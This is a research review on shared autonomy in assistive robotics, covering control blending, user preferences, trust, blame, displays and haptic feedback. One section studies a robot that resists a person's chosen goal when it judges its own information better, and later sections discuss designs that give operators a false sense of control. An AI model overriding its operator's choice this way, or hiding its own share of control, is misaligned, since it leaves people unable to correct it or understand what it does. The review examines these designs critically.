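When people can adjust the robot's share of control themselves, some choose less help than would make them fastest. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) had 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, tune the help they received from a robot arm. After trying manual control and three preset levels of help, participants told a researcher whether they wanted more or less. They tested the new setting and repeated this until satisfied, which took ten minutes on average.

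The researcher turned these requests into changes to three settings: the confidence at which the robot starts to help, the confidence at which its weight stops rising, and its highest weight. In the example below, the settings start at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, and each request changes them by 0.1 in the directions the paper lists.

| Setting | α at confidence 0.25 | α at confidence 0.5 | α at confidence 0.9 |
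|---|---|---|---|
| Before any request | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| After "more" | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| After "less" | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

At medium confidence, asking for more help has a much larger effect than asking for less. At low confidence, a person who asks for less help gets slightly more, because both requests lower the confidence at which help begins. Gopinath and colleagues changed several settings at once to make the difference easier to notice. The final settings therefore show what people accepted after trial and error, not necessarily the exact share of control they wanted.

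Each of the 17 people tuned the help for two tasks, which gave 34 final settings. Compared with the highest preset level of help, people were slower with seven of these settings and had to switch the joystick between sets of movements more often with 14. Collier and colleagues cite this study as showing that people chose settings that did not perform optimally, which is true of a minority of the settings on either measure.

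From the first task to the second, participants with spinal cord injuries asked for more help, while uninjured participants asked for less and did worse as a result. Uninjured people may find the steering easy enough to enjoy, or may care less about losing a few seconds in a laboratory. Only four participants were injured, so the contrast is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution about preferences measured in students.

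A later design, *User-customizable Shared Control* (2024), replaces indirect requests with settings the operator can see and edit in virtual reality. The stated reason is that arbitration can confuse novice operators and make the robot's behaviour harder to understand.

In a 2025 study by Collier and colleagues, people had a dial to set the weight given to the robot's input, but they rarely adjusted it while moving. Only 15.6% of trials included a change large enough for people to notice. The researchers had told participants that time didn't matter, which removed one of the main reasons to want help.

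### What people with disabilities chose

The people most likely to use assistive arms every day don't all want the most autonomy. Collier and colleagues describe an experiment that Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues published in 2012, in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm over three weeks, either manually or with full autonomy. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher for manual control.

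Javdani and colleagues report that the two modes took about the same time, so people gave up ease rather than speed for control, although the choice is often described as giving up performance. The study compared only the two extremes, so someone dissatisfied with a fully autonomous arm might still welcome one that does half of the steering.

A study of robot-assisted feeding, *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2020), offered users with mobility impairments several modes. Later papers summarise its findings differently. Collier and colleagues report that participants tended to prefer modes that took more effort but gave them more control. *SARI* cites the study, together with Gopinath and colleagues, as showing that disabled adults preferred shared autonomy to both full autonomy and full human control.

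Both summaries could be right if participants preferred a middle level of autonomy, which takes more effort than full autonomy and less than manual control. In both, people did not simply want the most autonomous mode. The study by Gopinath and colleagues is weaker support for the claim in *SARI*, because only four of their participants had a disability and none of the conditions they describe was full autonomy.

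Help doesn't always reduce people's sense of control. For *Independence in the Home* (2024), Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues spent a week with Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and cannot speak. He steered a mobile robot around his home with head movements. On the fifth day, he did three tasks, each with and without help lining up the gripper. The help saved one second when he cleared away cups, nearly four minutes when he removed a soiled towel, and nearly eight minutes when he fetched a drink can from about ten feet away. He agreed or strongly agreed that he felt in control, that the robot did what he wanted, and that he preferred having the help.

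The controller's design may explain this. It added the robot's contribution to Evans's command instead of averaging the two:

u = u_h + αu_r

The operator's command therefore keeps its full weight whatever α is. The robot could help only with alignment, so Evans alone drove forward, extended the arm and turned the wrist. When he was already moving a joint the robot could help with, the controller cut the robot's contribution to that joint to a fifth.

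Evans had taken part in many robotics studies and had suggested features for this system. He did each task only once with help and once without. His results show that one person can save a lot of time with help and still feel in control, but not how many others would feel the same.

### A robot that tries to change the person's mind

All these controllers treat the person's choice of goal as correct. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that has better information than the person about which goal to choose. For example, a person might steer towards the left of two bottles when the robot has information that this bottle is too heavy for it. The task may fail if the robot obeys, but if it always overrules the person, they may stop trusting it and stop using it.

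The robot estimates how willing the person is to change goals. In the model, a person who sees the robot heading for the other bottle switches to it with probability p at each step, and otherwise keeps steering toward their own. The robot's reward depends on which bottle it reaches, minus a penalty for every step on which the person and robot disagree.

Suppose the right bottle is worth 10 points more, reaching it takes 20 steps, and each step of disagreement subtracts 1 point. A person with p at 0.5 resists for about 2 steps on average, so insisting gains about 8 points. A person with p at 0.05 resists for about 13 steps, so insisting loses about 3. The robot isn't given p, but it can estimate it quickly. If it starts by assigning the two values equal probability and the person is still steering left after three chances to switch, the probability that p is 0.05 rises to about 87%, and the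 robot should give in.

In an experiment with 51 people clearing a table, teams with this adaptive robot performed significantly better than teams with a robot that always followed the person's preference, and people's trust in the adaptive robot stayed high. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), an overview of this line of work, adds a robot that always goes to the better goal, whatever the person prefers. That robot performs best by definition, but people reported less trust in it. Trust in the adaptive robot was comparable to trust in the one that always followed the person's preference.

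In this system, the joystick has no direct effect on the arm, so the operator's direct authority, in the terms used earlier, is zero. The robot alone chooses the motion and uses the person's steering only as evidence of their goal and their stubbornness. Without the penalty for disagreement, the robot's best plan would be to ignore the person. Any influence the operator has comes from persistence. People who gave way easily had less say over the outcome than those who insisted, although the robot was designed to keep the trust of both.

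That is a good thing only if the robot is right, which Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed. If the robot were wrong about which bottle was too heavy, the same method would lead the most cooperative people to the worse choice.

### Trust, satisfaction, preference and reliance

Trust, satisfaction, preference and reliance can each occur without the others, though researchers often use the terms interchangeably. Trust is a belief that the robot will do the right thing. Satisfaction is how the person feels about using it, and preference is which of the available options they would choose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the steering to the robot.

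The students who chose aggressive help on the hard task preferred it to the alternative, but they may still have had little trust in the robot. The user who stopped steering forward was relying on the robot. A person who cannot operate a robot arm alone may have to rely on its assistance without trusting or liking it.

In the later experiment by Javdani and colleagues, people steered less as assistance increased. That isn't necessarily a sign of reliance, because more assistance also leaves less steering to do.

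*A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* separates trusting beliefs from trusting behaviours such as compliance, which means doing what someone asks when one could refuse. Switching to the robot's bottle is close to compliance, but people may do it for reasons other than trust. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes a study in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about being in an experiment. Participants who switch bottles may be doing so out of politeness, or may not care which bottle goes first.

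Kim and colleagues' satisfaction scores can't confirm or contradict Nikolaidis and colleagues' trust ratings, because someone may trust a robot arm completely and still find it dull to watch.

### Does trust match what the robot does?

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the robot performs. Too much trust leads people to accept its mistakes, and too little leads them to reject useful help. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, a review of industrial systems, argues that people need calibrated trust especially when a robot changes its behaviour to suit them. A high trust rating doesn't show that trust is calibrated, since the robot's performance may not justify that much trust.

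In shared autonomy, an operator can also misjudge either how often the robot is right or how much of the motion it controls. Suppose the robot picks the correct object in eight reaches out of ten and its commands have a weight of 0.7 in the blend. An operator who expects it to be right eight times in ten has calibrated trust in its guesses. If they also believe that they do most of the steering, they will wrongly expect a light push to be enough to correct the other two reaches.

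Even users who know exactly how often a robot is wrong may not know when to resist it. After seeing the robot make a mistake, some of the students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study no longer trusted the aggressive rule. That was reasonable, since the robot was wrong in half of the tasks. But they also reported that they couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right. If they had distrusted it all the time, they would have lost the time it saved on the hard task. One user quoted in Dragan and Srinivasa's overview of this work said assistance is good "if you can tell that it is doing the right thing".

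Gopinath and colleagues came closest to asking about the robot's share. At the end of their study, people rated their own contribution to the task at 5.5 out of 7 on average and the system's at 5.1. The researchers did not compare these ratings with the weights the controller used. The ratings can't be converted into shares because a person could give both contributions a 7. Each rating also covered a whole session, during which the robot's weight varied widely.

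Newer trust ratings, such as those for the racing filters and for the robot that kept switching between two wrong objects, compare conditions but don't test whether trust is calibrated. Researchers could test this by stopping the robot partway through a reach, asking the operator how likely it is to be heading for the right object and how far a given push would turn it, and checking both answers against the controller.

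### Who gets the blame?

Blame seems to depend heavily on who people think was in control. In a study by Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and a colleague, participants usually blamed the robot for an error when they had been told that it was autonomous and that the human was only monitoring it, according to NC State, the researchers' university. An operator using a blended joystick isn't told who is in control, as these participants were, and has to judge from the motion.

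If blame follows perceived control, people who overestimate their share of control should blame themselves for some of the robot's mistakes, and people who feel overruled should blame the robot for some of their own. This is an inference from separate findings, and a direct test would need to vary the real share and the share people believe they have independently. A robot's explanations may also affect blame. Kim and Hinds (2006) studied how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect such judgements in *Who Should I Blame?*

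Most research on blame concerns simpler arrangements than blended control. Meier, Wylie and Laham note in *Who's to Blame?* that earlier studies looked at a single agent or at a machine under human supervision. Their own three studies, with 628 participants, examine a human and a machine that each contribute independently to a harmful outcome. Blending combines the two contributions into one command before the robot moves.

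Researchers face the same difficulty when they record failures. In 2015, Javdani and colleagues counted two failed grasps with each of two methods and attributed all four to the user, who had closed the hand too early or knocked the object over. But the robot was also helping to move the arm. Without knowing how the arm would have moved on the user's input alone, one can't tell whether the user knocked an object over because of the robot's help or in spite of it.

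Sometimes even that knowledge wouldn't settle who is at fault. In the water jug example, the gripper would have missed the jug under either command alone, but averaging the two commands made it hit the jug. The fault lies in the averaging rule, so a questionnaire that asks people to divide the blame between the operator and the robot leaves out the designer who chose the rule.

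## Should the interface show the robot's part or protect the feeling of control?

An interface should probably show the robot's goal, and the controller should leave the operator enough authority to overrule it. Seeing this goal helps the person and the robot settle on the same target, and in one study people recovered faster from mishaps when they could see what the controller was doing. Designers can also make people feel more in control without giving them more control, but the experiments mainly measured that feeling, so they don't show that feeling in control helps when the robot is wrong.

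Showing the robot's part would help operators with a decision they face constantly. When the gripper drifts to the right, they have to either resist or let it continue. If a screen showed a box around the glass the robot was aiming for, they could decide before the gripper got there. Woods and Sarter listed weak feedback about present and future behaviour among the causes of automation surprise, and a display addresses that cause.

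The case for protecting the feeling of control rests on attention and acceptance. People who feel that a machine is doing the work may stop following what it does and then struggle to take over when it fails, a problem engineers call being out of the loop. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* argues that drivers who lose their sense of agency may stop engaging actively and rely too much on the system. Ueda and colleagues apply the same argument to automated equipment in general, and mention the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. People may also refuse help that leaves them feeling overruled, or switch it off and lose its benefits. Some of Javdani and colleagues' participants disliked the method that made them faster.

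Showing the robot's part conflicts with protecting the feeling of control only when that feeling depends on not knowing what the robot did. An operator who feels in control because they haven't noticed that the robot has nine tenths of the weight might lose that feeling on seeing the figure. A display wouldn't take the feeling away if it comes from how well the arm responds to corrections.

### Showing the robot's goal

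Earlier studies had usually tested a display together with its own controller, so it was hard to tell which of the two had helped. Belsare and colleagues kept the controller fixed and varied only what their 25 participants saw on a tablet or heard through headphones. Each participant did two tasks under all six conditions. In the shelving task, they put drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the sorting task, they picked three of six objects from a cluttered table, in a set order, and put them in recycling bins.

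| Condition | What participants saw or heard | Preferred it for shelving | Preferred it for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | No assistance and no display | 1 | 2 |
| Assistance alone | Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Simple visual | A box around the likeliest target | 6 | 12 |
| Detailed visual | Boxes around all candidates, with names and confidence scores | 13 | 4 |
| Simple spoken | The target's name whenever the estimate changed | 3 | 4 |
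| Detailed spoken | The names and confidence scores of the likelier targets | 0 | 2 |

With every display, the software's estimate matched the person's goal more of the time than with assistance alone, and it switched between goals less often. Both improvements were significant in both tasks, and no display did significantly better than another. Since the software was the same throughout, the difference must have come from how people steered. Someone who sees the box on the wrong object can steer to correct it at once and stop correcting when the box moves. People are unlikely to have just gone along with the robot's choice in the sorting task, because the order was set.

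The effect on trust was less consistent. In the sorting task, the average trust rating was 5.52 out of 7 with the simple visual display and 4.56 with assistance alone, the only reliable increase. In the shelving task, the same display raised trust from 4.40 to 5.28, but this was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The two increases are similar in size, so they are weak evidence that the task matters. Showing the software's full set of probabilities did not consistently improve agreement or trust any further.

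The higher trust may well have been justified, because the robot had the right goal more of the time when people could see its estimate. But Belsare and colleagues didn't check whether people trusted the robot more when it was right than when it was wrong.

These displays showed the inferred goal but not the robot's share of the motion. Participants could have used the confidence scores in the detailed displays as a clue to that share, but only if they knew that the robot's weight rises with its confidence.

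### Showing the path and the correction

An operator who knows the robot's goal may still not understand its movements. An arm may have to swing away from an object because of its joint limits, and the operator may mistake this for a wrong guess about the goal. Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, tested whether also showing the planned path helps. Their 27 participants wore augmented-reality headsets, which overlay graphics on the wearer's view of the room, and steered a robot arm to grasp four objects. One group saw no graphics about the assistance, another saw a sphere around the inferred target, and the third saw the sphere and ghostly copies of the gripper along the robot's intended path. Each participant used three blending controllers, with the robot's weight at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99.

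| Graphics | Share of the grasp without operator input | Predictability (1 to 5) | Usability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.22 | 63 |
| Target only | 39% | 2.26 | 65 |
| Target and path | 58% | 3.15 | 77 |

Only the combination of target and path significantly raised predictability and the time people spent without steering. Usability did not differ significantly.

Brooks and Szafir interpret the time without steering as willingness to hand over control, but some of it may have been time spent studying the graphics. It also means different things at different weights, because when the operator lets go, a linear blend moves the arm at α times the speed of the robot's own command. With a weight of 0.25, the arm moves at a quarter of that speed. The experiment also had no trials designed to make the robot choose the wrong object, so it can't show whether people who handed over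 more control would have taken it back in time.

Belsare and colleagues found that showing the goal was enough, but they measured agreement about the goal, while Brooks and Szafir measured acceptance and predictability. The results may be compatible, because a person can know where an arm is going and still find its route confusing. The groups in the headset study were also small, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from showing the target alone.

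A robotic wheelchair interface came closer to displaying the robot's own contribution. *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance* (Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, 2018) describes a display with two arrows, a green one for the joystick command and a red one for the command sent to the wheels. Longer arrows meant faster commands, and the gap between the arrow tips was the input modification. A grey path on the floor showed where the joystick command would take the chair over the next two seconds, with green circles where that path met an obstacle. The user could therefore see the correction, the reason for it, and roughly what would have happened without it.

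The arrows work well here because the chair's controller passes the joystick command unchanged unless it predicts a collision. On an arm that blends the person's and the robot's commands, the two arrows would coincide whenever the person and the robot agreed, however much weight the blend gave the robot.

In a pilot study with 16 able-bodied people, the most appreciated graphic was a rear-view display, which mainly helps people see behind the chair and explains much less about what the controller is doing than the arrows do. Designers therefore can't assume that the graphic people like most is the one that best explains the controller.

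Zolotas and Demiris (2020), in *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*, found that the display in a later version of the system helped people recover faster from mishaps that happened because the chair didn't behave as they expected. This is some of the best evidence on what happens when things go wrong, but the chair was helping with navigation rather than guessing which object someone wanted, so the result may not carry over to an arm reaching for the wrong glass.

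### Feeling the correction

Abbink and colleagues' central argument for haptic shared control is that an operator can both feel a correction as a force on the stick and refuse it. The operator can relax and let the force guide them, actively give way to it, or tense their muscles and resist. As long as the machine can't push harder than the operator, the operator can always overrule it. The operator has no such choice when the two commands are mixed after the joystick. Abbink and colleagues add that this mixing changes how the vehicle responds to the stick over time. They expect this to weaken the operator's understanding of the vehicle, and with it the skill needed if the automation fails.

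How much authority this leaves the driver depends on how stiffly the machine holds the control. A stiff setting makes the machine's mistakes hard for the driver to overpower, while a weak one provides little help. Abbink and colleagues report that designers mostly seem to have set the stiffness by trial and error, often with good results. With one steering system they cite, by Griffiths and Gillespie, drivers followed their lane at least 30% better and visual demand fell by about 29%.

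Like input modification, guiding forces don't reveal the machine's influence when it agrees with the driver. If both are steering toward the same wheel angle, the driver feels no guiding force, however stiffly the machine holds that angle. But the driver can check by turning the wheel slightly and feeling how hard it resists, which an ordinary joystick doesn't allow.

A designer can also add force feedback to a safety filter. In *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation*, Zhang, Tron and Khurshid (2021) compared unassisted flying with three arrangements that used a control barrier function to find the safe command closest to the operator's. Any force on the stick was proportional to the difference between the two commands. To see how the arrangements differ, suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator pushes a gripper towards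 a limit at 0.4 m/s, the filter would allow 0.2 m/s, and the stick pushes back with 10 newtons for each metre per second of difference.

| Arrangement | Speed of the gripper | Force on the stick |
|---|---|---|
| Shared autonomy | 0.2 m/s | None |
| Haptic shared control | 0.4 m/s, unless the operator gives way | 2 newtons |
| Haptic shared autonomy | 0.2 m/s | 2 newtons |

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, twelve people flew a simulated drone on a search-and-rescue task, and haptic shared autonomy improved their performance and satisfaction. The study also found that adding force to the filter could improve agreement between person and robot, and that force feedback could improve people's awareness of the situation. Making the filter's intervention noticeable didn't spoil the experience, which is some evidence that the feeling of control doesn't depend on hiding it.

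The table also shows that in haptic shared control the operator can refuse the filter's correction, so the filter can't guarantee safety. In haptic shared autonomy the operator can feel the correction but can't refuse it, and the filter keeps its guarantee.

Operators may want different amounts of force near different obstacles. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) describes a way to teach a controller these preferences. An operator flies a drone, then watches a replay while feeling the recorded forces, and turns the force up or down at a few chosen moments. The software fills in the adjustments between those moments and changes how early and how strongly it responds to each kind of object. In one recorded simulator session, the training reduced the mean squared difference between the force the controller produced and the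 force the operator wanted by 23.1%.

In a demonstration with a real drone, the operator asked for more force near one obstacle, less near a second and none near a third, and the controller learned to respond that way. Zhang and Tron didn't measure trust or sense of agency. In their system, as in haptic shared control generally, the operator's command drives the drone unchanged, and the force is the only protection. An operator who switches off the force near an obstacle because it is annoying also loses the protection there.

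*An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (Varga, Fritz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of guiding forces on a larger group of 20 people, who steered a simulated surgical instrument to move a ring along a bent wire without touching it. In one mode, the hand control pushed them back towards the ideal path with a force that grew steadily with distance from it, up to 1.2 newtons. Average contacts with the wire fell from 31.9 to 20.9, and average time fell from 96 to 75 seconds. A second mode, gentle near the path and stiffer further out, produced smaller improvements that weren't statistically significant.

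On a scale from −3 to +3, the median rating for "I felt in full control of what I was doing" rose from −1 without guidance to +1 with the steady force, but this wasn't significant either. The participants used a flat screen, and Varga and colleagues note that its lack of depth cues may have made the forces more useful than they would be with a surgeon's stereoscopic display. The software also knew the correct path, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when a force guides them the wrong way. Nor does it show whether feeling the help mattered, because no condition gave the same help without a force that people could feel.

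### Making people feel more in control

Some researchers have tried to strengthen the feeling of control directly. Morita, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditory Feedback for Enhanced Sense of Agency in Shared Control*, used sound to blur the distinction between a person's movements and a robot's. Ten students in virtual reality moved a gripper to follow a cube. The gripper's position was a weighted average of the hand's position and the cube's, with the robot's share (the weight on the cube's position) set to one of six levels from 0 to 1. The researchers told participants that something might intervene, but raised the robot's share gradually over three seconds so that no sudden change would reveal the intervention.

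Participants heard a tone whose pitch followed the speed of their hand, the speed of the gripper, or the average of the two. In a fourth condition, they heard no tone. If the robot's weight in the blend is 0.5 and the hand stops while the cube moves at 8 cm/s, the gripper continues at 4 cm/s. The averaged tone then has the pitch for 2 cm/s, which is not the speed of the hand, the gripper, or the cube.

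Ratings of control fell as the robot's weight rose, with or without sound. At a weight of 0.5, these ratings were significantly higher with the mixed tone than with the hand's tone or silence. The sounds made no significant difference at any other weight and never significantly affected how well people thought they had done. With ten participants and comparisons at six weights, the one positive result could be due to chance.

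If the effect is real, it probably depends on hiding the robot's part in the movement. The tones that followed only the hand or only the gripper were accurate, and neither raised ratings significantly above silence. Morita and colleagues suggest that these tones may have made the mismatch between hand and gripper more obvious, while the mixed tone made it harder to tell who was responsible for the movement.

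The flashing circle that Nakashima and Kumada tested had a similar effect. In trials where the circle stopped by itself, a flash at the moment of the key press raised the average rating from 5.82 to 6.08 on a scale from 0 to 10 in one experiment, and from 5.07 to 5.51 in another. Ratings in trials where the key worked averaged 6.80 and 6.47, so the flash closed between a quarter and a third of the gap. A flash at a random moment lowered ratings, and a flashing square next to the circle made no significant difference. When the key always worked and participants knew it, the flash had no effect.

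The flash seemed to help most for the people whose feeling of control fell most under automation, with a correlation of 0.43. Part of that correlation arises because the researchers calculated both the fall and the gain from the flash by subtracting the same rating, the one for automatic trials without a flash. Someone who happened to give low ratings in those trials would appear to have both a large fall and a large gain.

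Nakashima and Kumada think such effects might help keep operators involved, but warn that an illusion of control could make people careless and cause accidents. They add that a designer who creates this illusion may be deceiving the user.

Ueda and colleagues' advice sounds more honest because it gives people some real control. In their cursor experiment, ratings of control held up until the computer had more than 90% of the weight, and they conclude that "a little contribution to control" may be enough to maintain the sense of agency while getting the most out of automation. But the computer in that experiment was always right, and a contribution large enough to preserve the feeling of control can be far too small to correct a mistake. If a robot with a weight of 0.9 commands full speed to the right, towards the glass, and the operator pushes the stick fully to the left, the executed command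 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the gripper keeps moving right at 80% of full speed. The operator could stop it only if the robot's weight were 0.5 or less, or if the push also changed the robot's estimate of the goal.

### When the robot is wrong

Engagement and acceptance are valuable mainly if they still help when assistance fails. The operator then needs to notice that the robot is assisting toward the wrong goal and have the skill to finish the task, and other people may need to work out who was responsible.

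Only the first of these has much evidence, and that evidence favours displays. Belsare and colleagues found that the robot spent less time with the wrong goal when people could see its estimate, but they didn't time how quickly anyone noticed an error. Zolotas and Demiris did measure recovery from mishaps in their wheelchair study.

People who feel more in control may catch mistakes sooner because they pay closer attention, but no comparable experiment shows that they do. In the first dot experiment by Wen and colleagues, hidden help raised the feeling of control, and only one of 17 people noticed that many key presses did nothing. Missing this probably contributed to their feeling of control, rather than the other way around. Either way, the feeling was not evidence that the keys were working, and operators who rely on it to judge their authority will sometimes be wrong.

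There is no good evidence that either aim helps people keep their skill. Abbink and colleagues expected haptic shared control to reduce over-reliance and loss of skill, but acknowledged there was little experimental evidence and called for research on long-term use. The racing drivers who had seen arrows showing each intervention were slightly slower than the unassisted group once their filter was removed, but the difference wasn't significant. Zolotas and colleagues had people drive the wheelchair route four times, the last time without the graphics, to check whether they had come to depend on them. That is the right kind of test, but the whole session took about half an hour, too short to show much about whether people keep a skill over months of use.

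Nakashima and Kumada cite research that links the feeling of control to learning, which is one argument for protecting that feeling. But skills need practice, and an operator gets little practice at movements that the robot is making, even if the operator feels in control of them.

None of these studies measured blame, so the argument about responsibility rests on inference. If blame follows perceived control, raising operators' feeling of control without raising their authority could make them blame themselves unfairly. Something similar happened in the flash experiment, where participants took more credit for a stop they hadn't caused.

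A display can also lead to unfair blame. If a box appears around the glass half a second before the gripper hits it, a recording of the screen would show that the operator was warned, and an investigator might conclude that the operator should have prevented the collision. But the operator may have had too little time to react, or their joystick input may have had only a tenth of the weight in the blended command. To judge fairly, the investigator would also need to know what the robot would have done if the operator had steered against it. For that, the software must record the robot's command and its weight as well as what was on the screen.

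### What a display costs

A display takes attention away from the task. Belsare and colleagues tested visual displays on a separate tablet, so people had to look away from the arm to read them. A few participants preferred the short spoken messages for this reason. The long ones were much less popular, and one participant called them "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". Speech is also slow. Reading out two objects with their probabilities takes about 20 words, or about eight seconds at an ordinary pace, and a controller can change its estimate many times in that period.

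Clutter also affects which display people prefer. As the first table shows, 13 people preferred the detailed visual display when shelving, but only four did when sorting, which involved more objects and so more boxes and numbers on the display. One participant who had liked the confidence scores when shelving said of sorting, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." A designer who tested only shelving, the simpler task, would have chosen a display that few people preferred for sorting.

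Touch leaves the eyes free but has drawbacks. Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, argue that systems that try to reproduce realistic touch may increase workload and depend on demanding hardware. They use wristbands that squeeze or vibrate in simple patterns to confirm that an action has worked or signal that something is wrong. Some people also prefer a control that doesn't push back. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), seven participants preferred a haptic control for its physical feedback, while five preferred a joystick because it was simple and familiar from games. A force that an able-bodied driver can easily overpower may also be too much for someone with weak arms, who is among the people most likely to need an assistive robot.

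*Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* (2022) describes an earlier study in which people accepted assistance more readily with both visual and haptic feedback than with haptic feedback alone. But each added feedback channel also gives the operator more to interpret while steering.

A less obvious drawback is that displays change what people do. Participants who could see the robot's path steered for less than half of each grasp. Brooks and Szafir suggest that seeing the path may also change which path people want to take. That may be harmless when the robot's route is as good as any other. But if people follow the robot's plan because they can see it, the operator's and robot's commands will agree more often even though the operator is deciding less. Researchers would then record less conflict and less input modification, and could mistake this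 for greater control.

### Can one interface serve both aims?

The interface can largely do both, because showing the robot's part sometimes makes people more willing to accept its help. People who saw the robot's target and path let it do more of the work. Drone operators were more satisfied when they could feel the filter's corrections. Racing drivers with a smooth filter felt more in control than those with a last-resort filter, even though arrows showed each intervention.

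Such an interface protects a feeling of control that the operator can test. In similar guidelines, Abbink and colleagues recommend that the operator always remain in control, interact continuously with the automation, and get continuous feedback about its actions and limits. They also ask for a practical benefit, such as better performance or less work. For the gripper, an interface based on this research might keep a simple box around the current target and draw the planned path when it departs from the direct one. A short vibration could signal that a safety filter has begun to remove part of the command. Confidence scores could appear on request, since their value depends heavily on the task.

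Showing the robot's weight is harder. The monitor in Collier and colleagues' study displayed it as a percentage, but a percentage doesn't tell an operator how far the arm would turn if they turned the stick. A more useful display might draw two arrows from the gripper, one showing its current direction and one showing where it would go if the operator steered fully against the robot. If the arrows pointed almost the same way, the operator would know that steering harder wouldn't help and that they should switch off the assistance. The software could calculate the second arrow by running a copy of the controller on the opposite stick position, as in the sensitivity test described earlier. None of these studies tried such a display. It might well make people feel less in control at first, because it would show them a limit on their authority that already existed.

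Morita and colleagues' mixed tone doesn't fit this kind of interface, because it would blur the difference between the operator's movement and the robot's while the arrows showed it. Some operators might still prefer the tone, such as someone who uses an assistive arm every day and would rather feel that the movement is their own. A designer could avoid deceiving them by offering it as a setting that they choose and understand. In Inoue and colleagues' dot task, help raised people's sense of agency even when they knew about it, so the tone might still work on users who know what it does. But they would still need an alarm that they can hear over the tone when the robot may have the wrong goal.
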